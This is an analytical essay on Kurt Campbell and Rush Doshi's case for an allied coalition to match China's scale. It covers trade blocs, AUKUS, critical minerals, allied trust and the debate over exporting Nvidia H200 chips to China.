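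Behind the barrier, members would give one another better terms than they give China, one sector at a time. Doshi's example is antibiotics. Most of the fermentation they require takes place in China, but Japan is investing in its own plants. If all the allies agreed to buy from Japan, its producers could make enough to bring down their costs. Other members would specialise in other products for which the group now depends on China. Doshi calls this a club, or even a cartel, and says that free trade among market economies began in the same way. Until costs fell, hospitals would have to pay more for Japanese drugs than for Chinese ones. Campbell and Doshi say little about who should pay, a question every government in the coalition would face in dozens of industries.

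They propose an international industrial investment bank, which would lend to companies that move supply chains for medicines, minerals and other strategic goods out of China. They would also let some allied investors skip national security reviews. An "economic Article 5" would commit the members to respond together, with sanctions, export controls or trade measures, when China puts economic pressure on one of them. China can now punish a single country with little harm to its own economy, but under the pledge it would risk its trade with the whole group. The threat would work only if China believed that a German carmaker would give up sales in China to help Japan or Australia, and an ally might well balk at such a loss when its own security is not at stake.

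### Submarines, repairs and investment

Doshi called AUKUS a "down payment" on allied scale. The United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which are among their most closely guarded military technologies. American submarines will first rotate through an Australian base, and the United States will then sell Australia some submarines. Britain and Australia will later build a new class called SSN-AUKUS.

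The project has moved forward under Trump. The Pentagon reviewed it and kept it, and in October 2026 named the USS Colorado as the first submarine of the rotating force (Ceder 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The preliminary design review for the new class ended in July, three months early (Langford 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*). Britain expects production to start in 2027 (Thomas 2026, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*). By December, five Australian companies were on a shortlist to make jigs and fixtures, the tools that hold parts in place during construction (Australian Defence Magazine 2026, *Australian industry moves closer to work on SSN-AUKUS*).

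But Australia has yet to receive a submarine. Its defence minister, Richard Marles, expects the first in the early 2030s, about a decade after the pact began, according to The Jakarta Post's *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says* (2026). Selling Australia an American submarine adds nothing to the coalition's total unless American yards build a replacement, and those yards are already stretched. The admiral in charge of American submarine programmes calls delivering the first of a new class of missile submarines in 2028 a "heavy lift", though he thinks it achievable, according to a summary of the trade press in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026), Charles Edel of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, fairly concludes that the pact has built the "scaffolding for deterrence" in its first five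 years, and that its members must now show that the scaffolding can bear weight.

Repair work has produced results sooner because it uses existing yards. Under Biden, Japanese workers began to repair American destroyers, which Campbell and Doshi call a "modest glimpse" of what is possible. Such repairs keep ships in the region and free space in American yards, but they do not add to the fleet. In March 2026, Cronin and Glick were still arguing that the United States should build a regional system for wartime repair.

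Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also invested more than $300 billion in industrial cooperation with the United States during Biden's term, and the investment continued to grow under Trump. This is the largest sum in the record, but Doshi and Campbell do not say how much of it went into ships, weapons or other goods in which China leads. They are much less impressed by Trump's trade deals with Japan, South Korea and Europe. In the newspaper article that The Salt Lake Tribune republished, they complained of "vague investment pledges" and urged Trump to demand specific, long-term investment in industries that the United States needs to rebuild. South Korea's offer to invest in American shipyards comes close to what they want, if its companies follow through.

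### Rare earths and a trading bloc

China's restrictions of 2025, which led Washington to back down, covered far more than rare earth minerals. Doshi told CFR that China also restricted exports of the equipment for refining them and for making batteries, so that other countries could not easily build their own plants. It also claimed authority over foreign products containing its rare earths. He said the American equivalent would be to require a licence from anyone sending China any chip made with American technology, however old, or any product containing one. He also blamed earlier American neglect. In the 1990s the United States let Chinese buyers acquire a domestic magnet manufacturer after they promised to keep its plants open, but they closed the plants and moved the equipment to China.

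This episode has done more than any essay to persuade the Trump administration to pursue a form of allied scale. On 4 February 2026, Vice President JD Vance asked representatives of 54 countries and the European Union to join a "trading bloc among allies and partners" for critical minerals. The Washington Examiner's *US seeks trading bloc to counter China grip on critical minerals* (2026) reports that he told them each had "become dependent on arrangements we did not choose", and proposed shared price floors and coordinated financing.

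A price floor is meant to protect new mines and refineries outside China. Chinese producers can flood the market until a newcomer goes bankrupt, and investors know it. Members of the bloc would use tariffs to hold up prices, according to PBS's *Vance says U.S. wants to create critical minerals trading bloc* (2026). If the floor for a metal were $100 per kilogram and a Chinese company offered it for $60, a $40 tariff would remove the discount. The new mine could survive, but every manufacturer in the bloc that used the metal would pay more. A country that stayed out could keep buying at $60, giving its factories an advantage over those inside.

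The agreement offered in February was nonbinding (E&E News, *White House entices allies with critical minerals plan*), although partners also pledged to work towards a binding one (Transport Topics, *Nations Back Trump Administration Pitch on Critical Minerals*). By June the talks were in difficulty, with America's closest economic partners worried about the plan's cost and who would govern it (Payne and Scheyder (2026), *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry*). The G7 countries settled for less that month, agreeing to align their stockpiles, have the International Energy Agency monitor supplies, and aim for a 60 per cent cap by 2030, presumably on the share of rare earths that any one country provides (Francis (2026), *G7 Acts on Critical Minerals as China Tightens Grip*). They also promised to coordinate a response if anyone restricted their access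 to minerals (Law360, *G7 Leaders Pledge To Secure Critical Mineral Supply Chains*), which amounts to an economic Article 5 for a single group of goods.

The Quad's foreign ministers said in May that they would mobilise $20 billion of public and private money for minerals, and its leaders signed several agreements in Manila in November, according to Hilotin (2026), in *Quad's big critical minerals push*. Trump said in Manila that the United States would catch up with China in rare earth production within ten months, which is hard to believe given China's dominance of refining. Governments have signed agreements faster than they have opened refineries. Cotula, Bulman and colleagues (2026), in *Critical minerals agreements*, count 114 such agreements between 2021 and 2026, and warn that they may favour the supply needs of large economies over the development of the countries that own the minerals.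 Those countries are mostly outside Campbell and Doshi's coalition, which can't replace Chinese supplies without them.

### The "Gorbachev moment"

The main objection to allied scale is that allies no longer trust the United States enough to build it. Campbell and Doshi raised this themselves in 2025. They warned that America's allies might surprise Trump just as the Soviet republics surprised Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not expect them to leave when he gave them more autonomy. Some allies were already considering nuclear weapons of their own, new regional groupings or closer ties with China. Doshi also told Schneider that Gorbachev's reforms had weakened the Soviet state's ability to get things done, and that he feared Trump's cuts were doing the same to American institutions.

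Allied grievances have since grown. Doshi wrote in 2026 that Trump had raised tariffs on allies, threatened to seize territory from a NATO member and dismissed allied worries about the war with Iran. Japan is the most awkward case for an economic Article 5. After a diplomatic dispute, China stopped sending Japan some minerals used in its aerospace, defence and chip industries, and Doshi writes that Trump was reluctant to support Tokyo. An ally that saw this would have little reason to risk its own trade with China by relying on an American promise.

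India shows that the damage can happen quickly but need not be permanent. After Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years. Yet India signed minerals agreements with the United States in 2026 and joined the Manila summit, the first meeting of Quad leaders in Trump's second term. In *Underestimating China*, published in the magazine India's World, the reviewer had seen an opportunity in Campbell and Doshi's plan and hoped that India would become a "pillar" of the coalition. Indian leaders seem willing to cooperate where they gain something, but not to give up their freedom to deal with Beijing.

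Other allies are hedging without leaving the American-led system. Le-Thu (2026) writes in *The Allies Who Cannot Afford to Quit America* that Trump has called allies freeloaders and imposed steep tariffs on them, but that American support is still the most effective deterrent against Chinese domination for those in Asia. A 2026 proposal on the website of REAP, a Stanford University research programme, recommends a standing dialogue between the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which it calls "institutionalized hedging" within the American-led system. Campbell and Doshi also want allies to help one another, but they expect the United States to organise it. If Europeans and Asians organise this help themselves because they doubt Washington, the coalition may gain capacity while the United States loses its say over how they use it.

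Many governments would rather not choose between the two powers, as Southeast Asian responses to the 2021 plan showed. Doshi explained part of the reason to CFR. Balancing against a strong state requires each country to trust that the others will not defect, and countries whose economies depend on China have massive incentives to do so. He was describing an Asia in which China had already taken Taiwan, but a milder version of the problem exists today. In CFR's *The China Challenge* (2025), he insists that the aim is to balance China, not contain it, but a government in Hanoi may not see much difference if it has to join common barriers against Chinese goods.

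Allies also have to consider what Americans might want after Trump. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours fewer military commitments, agrees with Campbell and Doshi that China is now America's equal but draws the opposite conclusion. Kavanagh (2026) argues in *A Second Island Chain Strategy for Asia* that the United States should end its defence alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines and withdraw to bases farther from China. If future US governments might adopt that view, a Japanese company has reason to hesitate before putting billions into an American shipyard.

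### Doshi's replies

In April 2025, Doshi still thought Trump might achieve allied scale by his own methods. He told Schneider that Biden had relied too much on persuasion and that some coercion could help. He said Trump needed eight to ten good trade deals, not the 75 that officials were discussing. Under these deals, allies would invest in America, spend more on defence and join a common barrier against Chinese goods in return for lower tariffs. By September, he and Campbell wrote of a Trumpian path "if it exists" and warned that coercion would use up trust over time. They complained that Trump was wasting his leverage on disputes such as how much American rice Japan should buy.

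According to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, Doshi gave three answers in 2026 to what he calls "the new pessimism". He argues that the alternatives, such as spheres of influence or an order led by China, would leave the United States and its partners poorer and less secure. This gives allies a reason to want the plan to work, but they could accept the argument and still doubt that Washington would keep its commitments.

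He also points out that the alliances have survived serious shocks before, including France's withdrawal from NATO's military command, Nixon's opening to China and the war in Iraq. These precedents are only partly reassuring, because no American president threatened to take an ally's territory in any of those disputes. A common fear of the Soviet Union also helped hold the allies together during the Cold War, whereas many of them fear China much less or need its market more.

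Doshi's best answer is that the allies still need the United States. China buys less from them than it used to, so they depend more on American customers, and they are buying record amounts of American weapons. Even the Trump administration eventually asked for a trading bloc. Events in 2026 give this argument some support, since governments with good reason to resent Trump still signed minerals agreements with him. But dependence also gives allies a motive to find other suppliers and customers, and Doshi admits that a new policy would have to ease their fear of relying on the United States more than it relies on them.

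The eight principles in his Stanford speech are largely advice for regaining that trust. Doshi says Washington should persuade allies that the worst policies came from one leader and not from the American political system. It should start with small projects, such as a joint shipbuilding effort, a contract to buy minerals or a shared weapons production line. It should also strike bargains in which investment flows both ways. He wants American officials to pay attention to politics inside allied countries, where bullying can make it impossible for a friendly leader to cooperate. They should build on groups such as the Quad, AUKUS and the G7, and offer a vision of the world that goes beyond balancing China. He also wants Congress to write commitments to allies into law, because a new president can easily reverse an executive order.

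Legislation would do the most to reassure a foreign company deciding on a twenty-year investment. Starting small is harder to reconcile with the urgency of the rest of the argument. A president who took office in 2029 and spent one term on pilot projects would not begin the large ones until 2033. That may be only three years before ageing starts to weaken China, on Doshi's shortest estimate.

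## Semiconductors and AI as a test of the argument

The coalition has to catch up with China in shipbuilding, batteries and rare earths, but it is already ahead in advanced chips because companies in several countries each do something the others can't. Chips are therefore the best existing example of allied scale, yet Campbell and Doshi made little use of this example in their 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs. They mentioned AI only twice, listing AI breakthroughs among the successes that had made Americans overconfident and expecting AI-driven robots to help China cope with a shortage of workers.

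Campbell and Doshi proposed that members of the coalition adopt common investment rules, export controls and research protections to keep technology from reaching China. Members would also invest together in components that few companies can make, from semiconductors to optical equipment. As part of this plan, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would run chip plants in the United States. Harmonised export laws would help American military technology reach allies faster. Campbell and Doshi credited the Biden administration with coordinating chip controls with Japan and the Netherlands, and wanted to go further. They did not discuss data centres or AI models.

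Doshi applied the argument to AI later, and mostly on his own. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he still treated AI mainly as a source of complacency. He said the launch of ChatGPT had made it seem that America could always come up with another breakthrough. By December he was calling computing power the one area of "singular American advantage".

Campbell made his clearest statement on the subject jointly with Doshi, in a newspaper article that The Salt Lake Tribune republished in September 2025. They warned that trading access to American semiconductors for "hazy promises" to buy American goods would do permanent damage and might push partners towards China. As deputy secretary of state, Campbell had also urged Congress to invest more in advanced technology, according to the International Business Times. Neither statement is a theory of AI competition, so the more ambitious claims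 that follow are Doshi's or those of his colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations.

### The layer China lacks

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the American company that leads the world in AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 was the best of Nvidia's previous generation, second only to its newer Blackwell line. Doshi responded the next day at a press briefing, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*.

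Doshi described AI as a stack of interdependent layers. Data centres need electricity, which China has in abundance. Companies need engineers to build and deploy models, and China has far more of them. Doshi also said, with some exaggeration, that China already makes all the phones, computers and other devices through which people will use AI. China lacks the processing power to train the best models and run them for huge numbers of users, and the H200 would help to supply it. This is why Doshi called the sales "possibly decisive in the AI race" (quoted in Phillips-Robins, 2025, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*).

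The Trump administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, wanted as much of the world as possible to use American technology. Doshi replied that it matters which layer of that technology other countries depend on. He compared selling the chips to handing out enriched uranium so that the nuclear revolution would run on American uranium. Chris McGuire, a colleague of Doshi's at the Council, shared the administration's goal but thought the sales would undermine it. To him, an American stack means American chips in American-owned data centres running American models. He thought that selling Nvidia chips to a Chinese cloud company that runs Chinese models would give a competitor better equipment.

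Doshi's greatest fear is about industry. He was less worried about an extra American chip in a Chinese missile that is already good. He said that Chinese leaders count four industrial revolutions: steam, which Britain won; electrification; mass manufacturing, which the United States won; and the one now under way. If China is first to apply AI to factories and robots, it could combine the new technology with an industrial base already much larger than America's. The United States might then be unable to keep up in the next round of innovation.

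This fits awkwardly with the British precedent he and Campbell rely on. They argue that a small country's technological lead fades once larger countries learn its methods. By that logic, the American lead in compute should fade too, and export controls can only delay it. Doshi's argument therefore works only if being first in AI brings a lasting advantage, or if the delay lasts until the coalition has rebuilt its factories. He did not choose between these at the briefing, but he rejected the idea, then under discussion in Washington, of selling China each new chip after eighteen months. In his view, China would not stay eighteen months behind, because it could apply the technology at a scale the United States can't match.

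### A lead that depends on allies

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that come partly from the Netherlands and Japan. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, are among the most important, and the Dutch company ASML is a leading supplier. Doshi therefore described the American advantage in compute as part of an "allied ecosystem". Taiwan may be the member whose loss would damage this advantage most. He and Campbell left Taiwan out of the coalition's totals in their *Foreign Affairs* essay but included it in their newspaper article that September.

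American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment keep China from making good chips in large numbers. If it could make them, it would not matter much whether Nvidia sold it any. McGuire argues that the controls have held SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

McGuire's account of how the allies agreed to these controls is the best evidence on how selling the H200 might harm cooperation with them. Washington first asked the allies to stop selling advanced equipment to China while American companies were still selling advanced chips there. The allies objected that they would lose a market and the Americans would gain one. In October 2022 the United States cut off its own advanced chip sales, and the Dutch and Japanese later agreed to restrict equipment. If Nvidia sells to China again, and the US government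 takes 25 per cent, the allies' original objection applies again.

Washington could try to force allies to comply. Dutch machines contain so much American technology that the United States could claim authority over their export even if the Dutch government lifted its own controls. McGuire concedes that allies might resent this and that it might look inconsistent. Congress has considered going further with the proposed MATCH Act. According to FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), the act would target older lithography machines already in China and could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years.

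The equipment controls show that a small group of allies can act together when they hold a near-monopoly and the United States shares the cost. They are weaker evidence that the coalition could build ships or make medicines together, because a government can refuse a licence at once, while a shipyard takes years to build and needs paying customers.

### How large the lead is

Two figures for the H200's power that circulated in December 2025 are both right, but they differ because they compare it with different chips. McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that it was more than six times as powerful as the H20, the best American chip then available in China. The H20 is an H200 that Nvidia weakened to comply with earlier rules. Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the H200 was about 30 per cent more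 powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip.

At the press briefing, McGuire left out the word "American" and said the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China. This doesn't match his own data. He gives the 910C about 80 per cent of the H200's advertised processing performance, which makes the H200 25 per cent better. In practice the gap is probably wider. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performed only 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200, which would make the H100 about two-thirds better.

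The number of chips matters more than either figure. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), McGuire estimated the total computing power of the chips each company produces in a year by multiplying the number of chips by the advertised performance of each. He used the companies' published plans for future chips and two sets of assumptions about Huawei's output.

| McGuire's assumptions and results | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
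|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5 per cent | 4 per cent | 2 per cent |

In the middle case, Huawei's share falls from below 3 per cent to 1 per cent by 2027, even though the company makes five times as many chips. The share falls because Nvidia's chips keep improving and Huawei's do not. According to Huawei's own plans, its main chips for 2026 will have less processing power than the 910C.

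These figures are forecasts, and McGuire strongly supports the controls, but he was fairly generous to Huawei. The US Commerce Department expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, half of his middle case. He left out smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon, but he also left out Google, whose chips he thinks added about a third to Nvidia's total. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so nobody outside Huawei knows how many of its recent chips were made in China.

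McGuire then asked what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. He chose that number because sales on that scale would roughly match China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The sales would at least triple the computing power that China could add that year, and give it more than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips equally and each put its share in a single data centre, each centre would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest then in operation.

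Phillips-Robins cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than two million AI chips in a year if there were no limits on sales. The institute estimates that these purchases would cut the American lead in total installed AI chips from more than ten to one to between 1.2 and 5 to one. That range is too wide to support a confident claim that the sales would be decisive, but a policy that might erase most of the lead needs a good justification.

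### The case for selling

Phillips-Robins thought the alarm was premature. A few hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that bought them, but would mostly replace chips that Chinese developers were already smuggling in or using remotely. Several million would be more serious. Washington could control the number through licences and release chips slowly in return for rare earths or other concessions. It had done something similar in the Gulf, where Trump announced deals for millions of chips in May 2025 and, six months later, officials approved only 35,000 for the first shipments. McGuire partly agreed, saying that a single H200 doesn't matter and that the danger lies in large numbers.

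Michael Horowitz, another Council fellow, called the decision an "own-goal" but also offered the best defence he could think of. If competition in AI lasts a generation, no single chip is critical, because neither country can shut the other out permanently. He added that military competition could peak much sooner, since many American commanders believe that Xi Jinping wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027. Controls that only delay China are more valuable if the most dangerous years come early.

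The strongest support for the sales came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose report on advanced industries Campbell and Doshi cite as evidence of China's strength. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that American bans give Huawei a protected market and the revenue to improve. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips also rely on its software, CUDA, and switching would be costly, so on this view selling the H200 keeps Chinese developers dependent and pays for Nvidia's research. Horowitz answered that attempts to drive out Chinese producers by flooding their home market have failed in every other industry for decades, because Beijing subsidises its companies until they can compete.

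ITIF also argues that China does not need the chips. It says that China has a surplus of computing capacity, with about a quarter of the world's total against 44 per cent for the United States. That gives the United States a lead of less than two to one, while the Institute for Progress puts it at more than ten to one. The most likely explanation is that ITIF counts data centres of all kinds, many of which are of little use for training large AI models. DeepSeek's chief executive and China's premier have both named the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint, so a surplus of capacity suited to that training seems unlikely.

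Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72, and a larger one planned for 2026 would join 8,192. ITIF takes this as proof that Nvidia faces real competition. The design may well be good, but Huawei would not have enough chips to match Nvidia's output. McGuire calculates that even in his high case Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable systems.

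Doshi questioned whether the sales would bring Nvidia any extra revenue. The same Taiwanese factories make chips for both countries, so a chip sold to China could be one fewer for an American customer. ITIF had cited executives, including Nvidia's own, who said electricity was a tighter limit than chips. But by May 2026, chip production had become a binding constraint on new computing capacity, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). That supports Doshi's point and weakens the claim that Nvidia needs Chinese customers to pay for its research.

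In September 2025, after Washington approved the H20, Beijing told its companies not to buy Nvidia chips. ITIF concluded that China prefers to protect Huawei. Doshi thought China was both protecting Huawei and bargaining, because it refused a chip it could nearly do without and Washington then offered a much better one, the H200. He also stressed that the United States got nothing in return, which makes the decision worse than the trade he and Campbell had warned against in September.

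Jessica Brandt, also at the Council, favoured renting computing power to Chinese companies. The United States could cut off a customer at any time and negotiate at each renewal. Chinese companies would still train their models on the rented chips, so her proposal protects American ownership of the data centres more than the American lead in AI.

### Sales, smuggling and rented chips in 2026

The Commerce Department turned Trump's announcement into a regulation on 13 January 2026. According to McGuire, it covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and equivalent chips. Each chip must pass through the United States for inspection and is subject to a 25 per cent duty, and the government reviews the buyers (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). The rule also caps exports to China at half of sales to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates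 that this would allow about 890,000 chips.

That is less than a third of the three million in McGuire's scenario, but more than the few hundred thousand that Phillips-Robins thought harmless. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, all of them weaker than an H200. Exports at the cap would therefore more than double the new computing power available to China from the two companies that year. In his high case, they would increase it by more than half. Actual exports could be lower than the cap. IAPS reported that Nvidia was going ahead with production for Chinese customers, but the sales still needed licences from Washington, and Beijing could discourage its companies from buying.

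Chinese companies have other ways to get American computing power. FDD Action cites an American indictment over more than $2.5 billion worth of diverted Nvidia servers. When Trump made his announcement, American rules let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, and some reportedly used banned chips in large data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A Chinese model can therefore run on American chips without any chip entering China. Neither Malaysia nor the Gulf states buying Nvidia chips in bulk are in Campbell and Doshi's coalition. Common export controls among the members would leave this gap open unless these countries also agreed to police it.

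The H200 could also help Chinese companies build data centres abroad. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips* that American AI executives expected this to change, and expected Alibaba and others to become new competitors around the world. If they are right, the United States could lose AI customers in third countries, much as Campbell and Doshi fear it will lose car buyers there.

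The Trump administration has meanwhile built its own coalition around chips and AI supply chains, called Pax Silica. In June 2026 the United States briefly restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic, which must have worried the coalition's members. Pax Silica's architect, Jacob Helberg, defended the curbs, saying they were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Doshi wrote the same year that allies may come to depend more on American AI models, and he counted this among the reasons their alliances with the United States could recover. But an ally that has lost access to those models, even for a few weeks, may decide that it needs its own.

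Chinese models were already close behind American ones when Trump approved H200 sales to China. McGuire put them several months behind in December 2025, and Phillips-Robins noted that Chinese developers were producing powerful models even without easy access to American chips. An American lead of more than ten to one in installed AI chips had therefore produced a lead of only months in models. Smuggled and rented chips probably explain part of this. American companies also use much of their compute for work other than training or running their public models. OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024.

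The small gap counts against the view that compute alone decides who has the best model. It does less to weaken Doshi's fear about industry, because running AI in millions of robots and factories would take enormous computing power even if the models were equally good. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to Congress in April, says that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. David Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that compute was still likely to be decisive and that China's best chips were falling further behind.

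A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI systems began to do most of the work of improving their successors, because the leading country could then widen its lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats this possibility as central to the debate over American controls. Its analysts think Washington must choose between using chips as a bargaining tool with China and enforcing its restrictions properly, and they expect it to end up somewhere in between. The Dutch and Japanese governments would then keep giving up sales for a policy that Washington itself applies only some of the time.
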